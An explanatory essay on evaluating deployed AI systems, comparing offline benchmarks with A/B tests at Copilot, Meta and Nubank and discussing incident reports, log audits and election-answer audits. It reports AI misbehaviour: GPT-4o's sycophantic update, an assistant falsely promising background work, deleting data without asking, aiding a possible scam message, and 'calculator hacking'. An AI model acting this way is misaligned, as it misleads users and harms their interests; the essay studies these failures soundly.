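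### Five benchmarks and twenty experiments at GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, suggests code in the editor while a developer types. The developer can accept a suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (November 2026) describes how the company replaced three models with one. One of the old models completed code at the cursor, another suggested edits nearby, and the third suggested edits further away. Phase 1 merged the two editing models, and phase 2 added completion. Microsoft put 24 candidate models into A/B experiments, most lasting at least a week, and ran 20 of these to the end.

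Microsoft compared the live results with scores on five offline benchmarks:

- Simulation Tests replay recorded editing sessions and add up points for good suggestions.
- Augmented HumanEval cuts a piece out of a program, has the model fill the gap, and runs the result.
- Output View Kind counts which types of suggestion the model makes and how often it makes none.
- Pseudo-Online Evaluation uses recorded situations in which a developer had accepted a suggestion, rejected one, or received none. A language model judges the candidate's suggestions in the light of what happened.
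- Qualitative Must-Haves, which Microsoft added late in phase 1, contains 19 cases based on mistakes that the team had seen before.

The table shows some of the rank correlations between these scores and the live results. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures put the candidates in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Offline score | Live outcome per user | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
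| Simulation Tests, total | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Pseudo-Online, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Pseudo-Online, ratio of acceptances to rejections | Characters kept for 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line | Characters kept for 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |

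Models with higher Simulation Tests totals got slightly more acceptances and many more dismissals in live use. This is probably because the total adds up points for suggestions in situations that call for one, so a model that suggests more often tends to score higher, but it also interrupts users more often. A team that picked the candidate with the highest total could easily have ended up with the one users found most annoying.

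A higher Pseudo-Online ratio correlated with fewer dismissals in both phases, which makes sense because the benchmark was built from real rejections. The ratio had no consistent relationship with how much code developers kept. If these correlations are real, the benchmark was more useful for spotting unwanted suggestions than for recognising valuable ones, but none of the correlations Microsoft shows is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

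### Why ten experiments leave the question open

Each correlation is based on only 8 to 10 experiments, because each candidate contributes one point no matter how many thousands of developers tried it. If an offline score were unrelated to a live outcome, the rank correlation would still fall beyond ±0.65 about one time in twenty with ten experiments, and beyond ±0.74 equally often with eight. For the correlation between the Pseudo-Online ratio and dismissals, Microsoft's 95% intervals run from −0.95 to −0.09 in phase 1 and from −0.92 to +0.34 in phase 2. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within ±0.2 would take roughly 55 experiments.

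The 0.84 correlation for Simulation Tests is not significant after correcting for all the correlations Microsoft calculated, of which there were at least 32. It would be significant if it were the only one tested.

Two other effects make real relationships look weaker than they are. One is noise in both measurements. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a study from Spotify, shows that the observed squared correlation equals the true one multiplied by the share of variance in each measure that is real. If 80% of the variance in the offline changes and 50% in the live changes is real, a true squared correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Copilot's live results are noisy enough for this to matter, since the margins of error on dismissals for the two shipped systems are 10% to 19%.

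The other effect is selection. Microsoft used the benchmarks to decide which candidates to test live, so those that scored poorly were never tested live, and it stopped four experiments early, mostly because of clear regressions. If an offline score correlates at 0.6 with the live outcome across all candidates, but only the top tenth by that score go live, the correlation among them drops to about 0.3. The weak correlations at Copilot are therefore poor evidence that the benchmarks are useless, and they don't justify skipping the live test either.

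### Users get a product, not a model

The editor software, or client, decides when to ask the model for a suggestion, how to display it, and when to remove it. Microsoft tested its final model twice against the old system, first alone and then with four changes to the client. The figures are relative changes with 95% margins of error:

| Live outcome | New model alone | New model and client changes |
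| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% ± 12.20 | −10.06% ± 9.85 |
| Characters kept for 5 minutes | −11.6% ± 7.8 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.8% ± 1.6 | −11.0% ± 1.1 |

The same model did worse than the old system on dismissals in one experiment and better in the other. Neither result is significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 metrics in each experiment (p = 0.049 and 0.045). A test of one client change, with the model held fixed, gave much stronger evidence. Suggestions that the developer had ignored sometimes came back in a different form. Preventing this cut dismissals by 22.4%, with a p-value close to zero, although suggestions took about 4% longer to appear.

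Another client change was to display the first part of a suggestion while the model was still generating the rest. Turning this feature off lowered acceptances by 10.2%. A benchmark that scores the finished text couldn't have predicted the drop, because the feature affects only how the text is displayed.

Conversely, good benchmark results don't guarantee that a model can replace another model. The merged editing model from phase 1 solved 92% of the single-line tasks in Augmented HumanEval. When Microsoft also used it for completion, in place of the separate completion model, accepted suggestions fell by 22%.

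### What the breakdown by type of suggestion adds

Copilot shows some suggestions as "ghost text", grey text in the line where the code would go, and others in more conspicuous ways, such as a side-by-side view. Microsoft broke down the final experiment by these types:

| Share of shown suggestions that developers dismissed | Old system | New model and client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ghost text | 2.41% | 1.74% |
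| Other types | 6.89% | 5.29% |

The new system showed 12% less ghost text per user and more of the other types. Ghost text dismissals fell by more than a third, which accounts for the whole drop in total dismissals. Dismissals of the other types rose because the system showed more of them, even though users dismissed a smaller share. A developer who mostly gets side-by-side suggestions may find the new version more intrusive, which the overall 10% drop doesn't show.

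The lower rates in both rows are weaker evidence of better suggestions than they seem, because the system selects which type to show. Suppose developers dismiss a certain kind of suggestion 4% of the time, and the new version displays it side by side instead of as ghost text. Because 4% is above the average rate for ghost text but below the average for the other types, this change lowers both rates without improving any suggestion. Comparing total dismissals per user avoids this problem, because random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable.

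### Repeated tests and lucky winners

Twenty completed experiments with 12 metrics each make 240 comparisons. If no candidate had changed any metric, about 12 of these comparisons would still have been significant at the 5% level by chance. Microsoft acknowledges that it doesn't correct for this in its main results.

Choosing the version with the best result tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose the shop tests ten new versions that are all exactly as good as the old one, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. On average, the best-looking version will seem 3 points better than the old one. The shop can get an unbiased estimate by testing the winner again on new customers. Microsoft's published figures for its shipped models may be too favourable because they come from the same experiments it used to select those models.

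Low precision exaggerates effects even when an experiment tests only one candidate. The experiment with the client changes had a margin of error of 9.85%, so an estimated fall in dismissals had to be at least that large to be significant. If the true fall was 5%, any significant estimate of it had to be at least nearly twice the true size.

Looking at the results too often is another form of repeated testing. If the shop checks every working day for two weeks and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% instead of 5%. It should fix the end date in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

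With guardrail metrics, the opposite error is to treat a non-significant change as evidence of no harm. In phase 1, dismissals rose by 16.0% ± 19.1, and Microsoft lists this among the metrics with no significant regression, but the result is compatible with a 35% increase. To show that a guardrail held, the shop should decide how large a deterioration it could accept and check that the whole interval stays within that limit.

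### Short experiments and rare harms

Copilot's experiments lasted between 5 and 14 days, and the last check on accepted code came five minutes after the developer accepted it. A suggestion could therefore count as a success even if someone found a security hole in it months later. The shop has the same problem with wrong answers about warranties, which customers notice only when something breaks. Short experiments can also measure people's behavior while they are still trying out a new feature or getting used to it.

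Live A/B experiments are poor at detecting rare harms. If the old version gives dangerous advice to one customer in 10,000 and the new version gives it to two, detecting the difference takes about 235,000 customers per group. It also requires a metric that records dangerous advice, and most dashboards would just count these conversations as completed.

Offline and live tests can both miss even common faults. In the second round of phase 1, two candidates met all of Microsoft's quantitative criteria, offline and live. When the team used them, it found that they made suggestions too often, put code in the wrong place and duplicated lines. Those failures led to the 19-case benchmark.

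### When an A/B test picks the worse algorithm more often

Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, found a case in which an offline method was more accurate than an A/B test. They simulated a video recommendation service with two algorithms of known quality and repeated the comparison 10,000 times. The A/B test picked the worse algorithm in 27.49% of trials, and the offline method did so in 9.05%.

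The offline method uses only the logs of algorithm A. To estimate how algorithm B would have done, it weights each logged video, as in importance sampling, by the probability that B would have shown it divided by the probability that A would. Both estimates come from the same viewers, so if those viewers are unusually enthusiastic, both estimates are too high and the error largely cancels in the difference, as in a paired comparison of two models on the same tasks. The two groups in an A/B test are different people, so their sampling errors don't cancel in this way.

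The result depends on the two algorithms being fairly similar and the samples being small. When algorithms differ a lot, some weights become very large and the offline estimate becomes unreliable. The result also depends on both algorithms choosing videos at random with known probabilities, and on the simulation taking its outcomes from a complete record of how 1,411 people watched 3,327 videos.

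Chatbots rarely meet these conditions. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small differences multiply. If a new version makes each of 200 tokens 5% less likely, the reply becomes nearly 30,000 times less likely. The method reweights the reactions of real users, so its success is not evidence about benchmarks that a program or a language model grades.

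Konishi and colleagues don't recommend giving up A/B tests. They propose a better way to analyse them, which gives each result in both groups the weight

$$\frac{\pi_A - \pi_B}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the probabilities that each algorithm would show that video to that user. Videos that both algorithms are equally likely to show get a weight of zero, since they reveal nothing about the difference. Adding up the weighted results of each group, divided by its size, estimates how much better A is than B. In one simulation, this needed 100 to 200 samples for an error rate of 5%, where the usual averages needed 350 to 400.

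The shop can't calculate such probabilities for whole replies, but it can use an older method that adjusts each customer's result for their behaviour before the experiment. If the result and the earlier behaviour have a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment reduces the variance by a quarter. This works only for customers whose earlier behaviour the shop has recorded.

### Offline predictions at Meta and Nubank

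Li and colleagues had more live data than Microsoft, with 489 comparisons between a new version and its control, from 27 experiments on Meta's assistant. They trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would return within six hours. Each candidate version then answered 4,832 fixed prompts, and the classifier scored the answers. A formula fitted to earlier experiments combined this score with three other features to predict the change in engagement over seven days. They then applied the formula unchanged to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

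The classifier's score alone did badly. Of its 72 definite predictions, 24 were right, 31 had the wrong direction, and in the other 17 the live difference wasn't significant. Of the full formula's 75 predictions, 58 were right and none had the wrong direction.

Most of this improvement comes from one feature, which records whether the new model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier compared with its control. The results differ sharply between the two kinds of comparison:

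| Comparison | Classifier alone: right, wrong direction | Full formula: right, wrong direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different tiers (35) | 1, 31 | 33, 0 |
| Same tier (78) | 23, 0 | 25, 0 |

Between tiers, the formula mainly had to reverse the classifier's ranking. Within a tier, where teams compare prompts or training checkpoints, it made 42 predictions. The live experiment confirmed 25 and found no significant difference for the other 17. This makes the formula useful for deciding what to test first, as Li and colleagues recommend. However, they chose the split by tier after seeing the outcomes, and the formula predicts engagement, which they stress is not the same as users' welfare.

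Gupta and colleagues report a closer match between offline and live results at Nubank, a digital bank with over 100 million users. They compared versions V0 to V10 of an agent that helps customers whose bank card hasn't arrived. The two versions with the largest drops in offline failures, about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in customer satisfaction. V6 hardly improved on either measure. The final agent also resolved more cases without human help, so it didn't get its better ratings by handing difficult customers to staff.

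They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient or interval, and they had used the offline scores to drop unpromising versions. The versions also differed so much that almost any sensible test would detect it. V0 could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer, while later ones could track a delivery and order a new card. Copilot's candidates were variations on one design, so their offline scores had to detect much smaller differences. A team deciding whether to trust its own scores should look at studies with differences about as small as the ones it needs to judge.

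Whether offline and live rankings agree also depends on the metric. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks AI code review tools twice, once on 50 fixed code changes and once by how developers responded to the tools' comments on over 500,000 real ones. The two rankings agreed fairly well when based on precision, the share of comments that were worthwhile (correlation 0.69), but not when based on a score that also counts missed problems (−0.05). The live half isn't an experiment, because each project chooses its own tool.

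### Deciding which changes can skip the live test

Schultzberg uses a company's past experiments to set a rule for new changes. The company estimates how the offline results of past changes related to their live effects, after removing the noise from both. It then calculates the probability that a new change's live effect is zero or negative, given its offline result. It ships the change if that risk is below a limit such as 10%, drops it if the chance of a benefit is below 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

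In the paper's example of a support agent, the squared correlation between true offline and live effects is 0.6, which is stronger than most companies could show. Under the rule, a company ships changes that gain at least 2.94 points offline and drops those that lose at least 3.02. This decides 20% of changes, and the other 80% still need a live test.

The rule assumes that the next change resembles the past ones, so a record of prompt edits does not help predict the effect of switching to a new model. It also assumes that the grader treats both versions alike. In Schultzberg's example, a language model grader recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, which turns a real improvement of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points.

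Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the live tests measured clicks. Clarity explained about 2% of the variation in clicks, so the rule was to test every headline live. That was the right decision because the score didn't measure what the site wanted.

A company that ships changes on offline scores alone no longer learns whether those changes work. If offline scores become worse at predicting live results, the remaining A/B tests may not reveal it, because they cover only the changes with middling scores. Schultzberg therefore recommends running live tests on a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip them.

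## Logs, incident reports and audits of deployed systems

Once every customer has the new assistant, the shop no longer has a control group, only logs, complaints and, if something goes badly wrong, its own incident report. AI companies have far more of the same material. These records often reveal failures that every earlier test missed, but they rarely give a trustworthy failure rate, because nobody picked the cases at random.

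### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

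A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what the company knew before the release:

- Offline tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. In such tests OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.
- Some of the expert testers, who spend time chatting with each new model, reported that it "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its changed tone and style, so the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

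No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the pre-release checks. So the company had only a vague unease to weigh against the favourable numbers. It released the update because the people who had tried it liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

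A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped. People often approve of answers that flatter them, so flattery can raise ratings, and testing with more users would only have made the apparent improvement look more certain. Training probably made the problem worse. Among other changes, the update added a reward for the kind of answers users gave a thumbs-up, so OpenAI trained the model partly on the same type of rating it later used to evaluate the model.

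Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates before release, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It is hard to tell from one incident whether giving hands-on testing more weight helps, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If this happens often, their unease is a poor reason to stop an update.

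### Three faults at Anthropic

OpenAI needed only a couple of days to notice its mistake, since the update reached everybody at about the same time. Anthropic needed weeks to find three faults in the summer of 2025 that affected only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains them:

| Fault | Models | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system sent some ordinary requests to servers meant for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; first fix September 4 |
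| Misconfigured servers put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to September 4 (September 12 for Opus 3) |

According to Anthropic, the first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests over its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, and less than 0.0004% of those made through Google's, Vertex AI. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

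A fault that affects few requests can reach many people because each person sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of being hit at least once. The actual errors were spread less evenly, because a server that had handled a request was likely to get the follow-up messages too. Some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other even though all of them were accurate.

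Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hides the mistake when a test scores only the final result. The size of the fault also made it hard to detect. If a test of single requests had the same 0.8% share of misrouting, its average score would fall by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request failed. At a 16% share, the average would fall by only 1.6 points if misrouted requests failed 10 points more often than the rest. For comparison, Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between identical passes over 500 tasks.

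User feedback was noisy too, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish the reports from normal ups and downs. Suppose a service sends 100,000 replies a day and 1% of them get a thumbs-down. That is 1,000 a day, give or take about 32 by chance. If faulty replies get a thumbs-down 5% of the time, a fault in 0.8% of replies adds 32, which nobody would notice. A fault in 16% of replies for a whole day would add 640.

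Those averages covered all servers together. Treating each group of servers as a slice, with its own failure rate, would probably have exposed the misrouting much sooner. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. It has also developed tests that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones.

Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic's engineers have only limited access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, so they often couldn't look at the exchanges that had gone wrong. The compiler bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

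### A similar report seven months later

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more changes that had made its coding agent worse. They affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

1. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking could make the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on April 7.
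2. On March 26, it changed what happens when a user returns to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it went on deleting it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
3. On April 16, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later, after one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for two models.

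The second fault got past human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and Anthropic's own staff, who used the product every day. Many of them had a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

An incident report can establish a cause more firmly if engineers can switch the fault on and off. For the compiler bug of 2025, Anthropic had a short program that produced the wrong result on Google's AI chips and the right one on ordinary processors, which is very strong evidence of the cause. The company couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution, so it remains unknown whether Sonnet 4 ever had the problem.

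The evidence on the length limit is weaker, although Anthropic did compare the model with and without the instruction. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much the one that dropped normally varies, and enough evaluations will produce a drop in one of them by chance. Chance is less likely here because both models lost 3%. The evidence for OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy is weaker still. OpenAI suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, caused it together, but it calls this an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without any of them.

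Nobody can work out how often AI services fail from published incident reports, because companies report only the faults they have noticed and decided to make public. Anthropic's two detailed accounts are therefore not evidence that its service fails more often than that of a competitor that has published none.

### Who complains

User reports prompted the investigation in both of Anthropic's cases. Such reports are very good at revealing that something is wrong, and a single reproducible example can be enough for an engineer to find the bug. They are a much worse measure of how often things go wrong, because the share of failures that people report varies enormously.

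Suppose the shop's assistant is rude to 100 customers in a month and gives 500 others wrong information about their warranty. One in five of the customers it was rude to complains, since rudeness is obvious, but only one in a hundred of the misinformed customers does. The shop gets 20 complaints about rudeness and 5 about warranties, and concludes that rudeness is the bigger problem. Changes in the totals over time can also mislead, because complaints go up if the shop makes its feedback button larger or a newspaper writes about the assistant, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

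It is also hard to tell why users don't complain. When Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code to medium, it showed users several notices about how to change the setting, and most kept the new default. Anthropic still reversed the decision because of the users who objected. Those who kept the default may have been content with medium effort, but they may equally have dismissed the notices or never connected the worse answers with the setting.

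Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many failures go unreported. They had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model marked 63% of them as containing a failure. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these conversations and a clear sign in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

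The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations are. In 63% of them the user wrote only one message, and someone who never writes again cannot complain in the chat. Among conversations with more than one user message, half of the failures were still invisible, so a company that looks only for angry or corrective messages will miss much of what goes wrong even when people keep talking.

No person checked most of the classifications. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels in a sample of 10,000, but two language models can share a mistake. They also made their final judgement from a summary of signals, such as "user expresses frustration", without seeing the conversation again. (This raised their agreement, which doesn't prove that it made them more accurate.)

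To see whether newer models fail in the same way, Potts and Sudhof had four of them answer 2,000 of the single messages again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so the experiment can't show how users react to newer models' failures.

Of the ten most common subjects, software development was most strongly associated with visible failures, the ones users complain about. Programmers can run the code and see it fail, while someone who asks about history may never find out that the answer was wrong. Complaints therefore over-represent the subjects, and probably the users, for which errors are easy to spot.

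The shop's staff can correct for this by reading a random sample of conversations, including ones that nobody complained about. If they read 300 and find 18 failures, the estimated failure rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 9.3%. If only 2 of those 18 customers complained, the staff also learn that their complaint statistics miss most failures.

### Searching logs for failures that nobody listed

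A random sample of 300 conversations will seldom include a failure that happens once in 10,000, and nobody can read millions of conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI narrows the search. The method is based on the idea that people react when an answer doesn't help them, even if they don't realise that the assistant is at fault.

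1. A reasoning model reads past conversations and looks for those in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. It judges whether something the assistant did might have caused this, quotes the evidence and rates the severity.
3. Models then group the cases by theme, so that a person can see which kinds of failure recur.

One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and complained that all the data was gone. A grader who saw only the code might well have passed it. In another case, the assistant kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

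Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't give the two rates behind this ratio, which determine how many conversations a reviewer must read to find a violation. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of these break the rules, compared with 1% of the others. A reviewer of the conversations flagged for worsening mood would still have to read about 50 to find each violation, compared with about 100 among the others. Over 90% of all violations would be in the unflagged conversations.

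The results therefore depend heavily on step 2, which in turn depends on how good the judging model is. OpenAI tested judging models on a collection of real and deliberately provoked conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, and o3 better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. The collection contained a larger share of bad conversations than real traffic does, which makes every judge look better than it would in deployment. If a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, about 98% of its flags are correct when half of the conversations are bad, but only about 29% are correct when 1% are bad.

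Sheahan also checked that the method finds known differences between models. For example, it found that problems with GPT-5 concerned tone more often than problems with GPT-4o did, which matches what people wrote on social media when GPT-5 came out. This shows that the method can detect a failure of a familiar size, as OpenAI's replay audit did when it found calculator hacking in hindsight. The number of unfamiliar failures it misses is unknown. People also chose which model to use, and used the models in different months, so such differences don't show the effect of changing the model.

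A search that starts from worsening moods is poor at finding the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update in 2025, because flattered users usually feel better. It also misses harm to other people unless the user is upset too. The search did find a conversation in which the assistant helped write a message begging someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam, but only because the message described the sender's distress. Sheahan calls this catch "fortunate".

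Some odd habits are harmless in any single conversation, so a judge that reads conversations one at a time has no reason to flag them. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that no failing test or training metric pointed to the habit, and that it became hard to miss only over several generations of models. Comparing word counts in the old and new models' answers would show the change without a judge.

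As with its replays, OpenAI searches only the conversations of users whose settings let it use their data to improve its models. Searching more of these conversations wouldn't reveal how often the models fail for other users. Suppose 70% of the shop's customers let it read their conversations, and the assistant fails in 2% of those. If the other 30% of customers write equally often and nothing else is known about them, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. Reading a million more conversations from the first group wouldn't narrow this range. The true rate is surely nearer the lower end, but the shop can't tell from its logs how near.

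### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

People outside the companies have no logs to search, so they ask the chatbots questions themselves. In the largest recent example, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to test how ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search answered questions about the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the firm had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. The firm took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

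In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a false or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were false or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Gardner doesn't state the size of the October sample, which is certainly much smaller than the 151,872 answers in the headline. If it had 60 voting answers for each chatbot, Claude's interval would run from 23% to 46% and Copilot's from 16% to 37%. That would be enough to conclude that both did worse than they should, but not which was worse. The chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions and 14% of the same questions in English, but this comparison is also weak because the Spanish part of the audit used only four questions, in three states.

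The error rates may also depend on how Dewey Digital accessed the chatbots. The apps and websites that voters use can give different answers from the interfaces meant for developers, and Gardner doesn't say which Dewey Digital used.

A developer interface, or API, lets a program send text straight to a model. A consumer chatbot runs the same model inside a product that can add its own instructions, web search, safeguards, today's date and the user's past conversations. For voting questions, web search may matter most, because without it a model can only repeat the deadlines in its training data. The product can also perform worse than the API. The faults that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026 didn't affect Anthropic's API, so tests run through the API in those weeks would have missed them.

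In 2024, the organisers of an earlier election audit with about 50 experts acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that the developer interfaces (APIs) they had used don't always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. They defended their choice by saying that chatbots and many other products rely on these interfaces. A test through an API may therefore overstate the errors people see in the chatbot's own app, but still reflect what they get from another company's product that uses the same API without adding search or safeguards.

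States United's *AI and Elections*, another study from before the 2026 midterms, avoided the problem by testing what voters see. The researchers used a free ChatGPT account and tried Google's AI in a private browser window and with a browsing history. They found the answers incomplete and inconsistent, although accuracy was improving. This method is slower, and each account with its own history represents only one user.

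An auditor could find out with little effort how much the interface matters by putting the same questions to a chatbot through its API and its website on the same day, asking each one several times because the answers vary, and publishing both sets of answers. Similar error rates wouldn't show that the interfaces behave alike, because each could get a third of the questions wrong but fail on different ones. If the website's safeguards and search cut the error rate from 33% to 17%, a test with about 100 unrelated questions through each interface would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if each question were asked only once.
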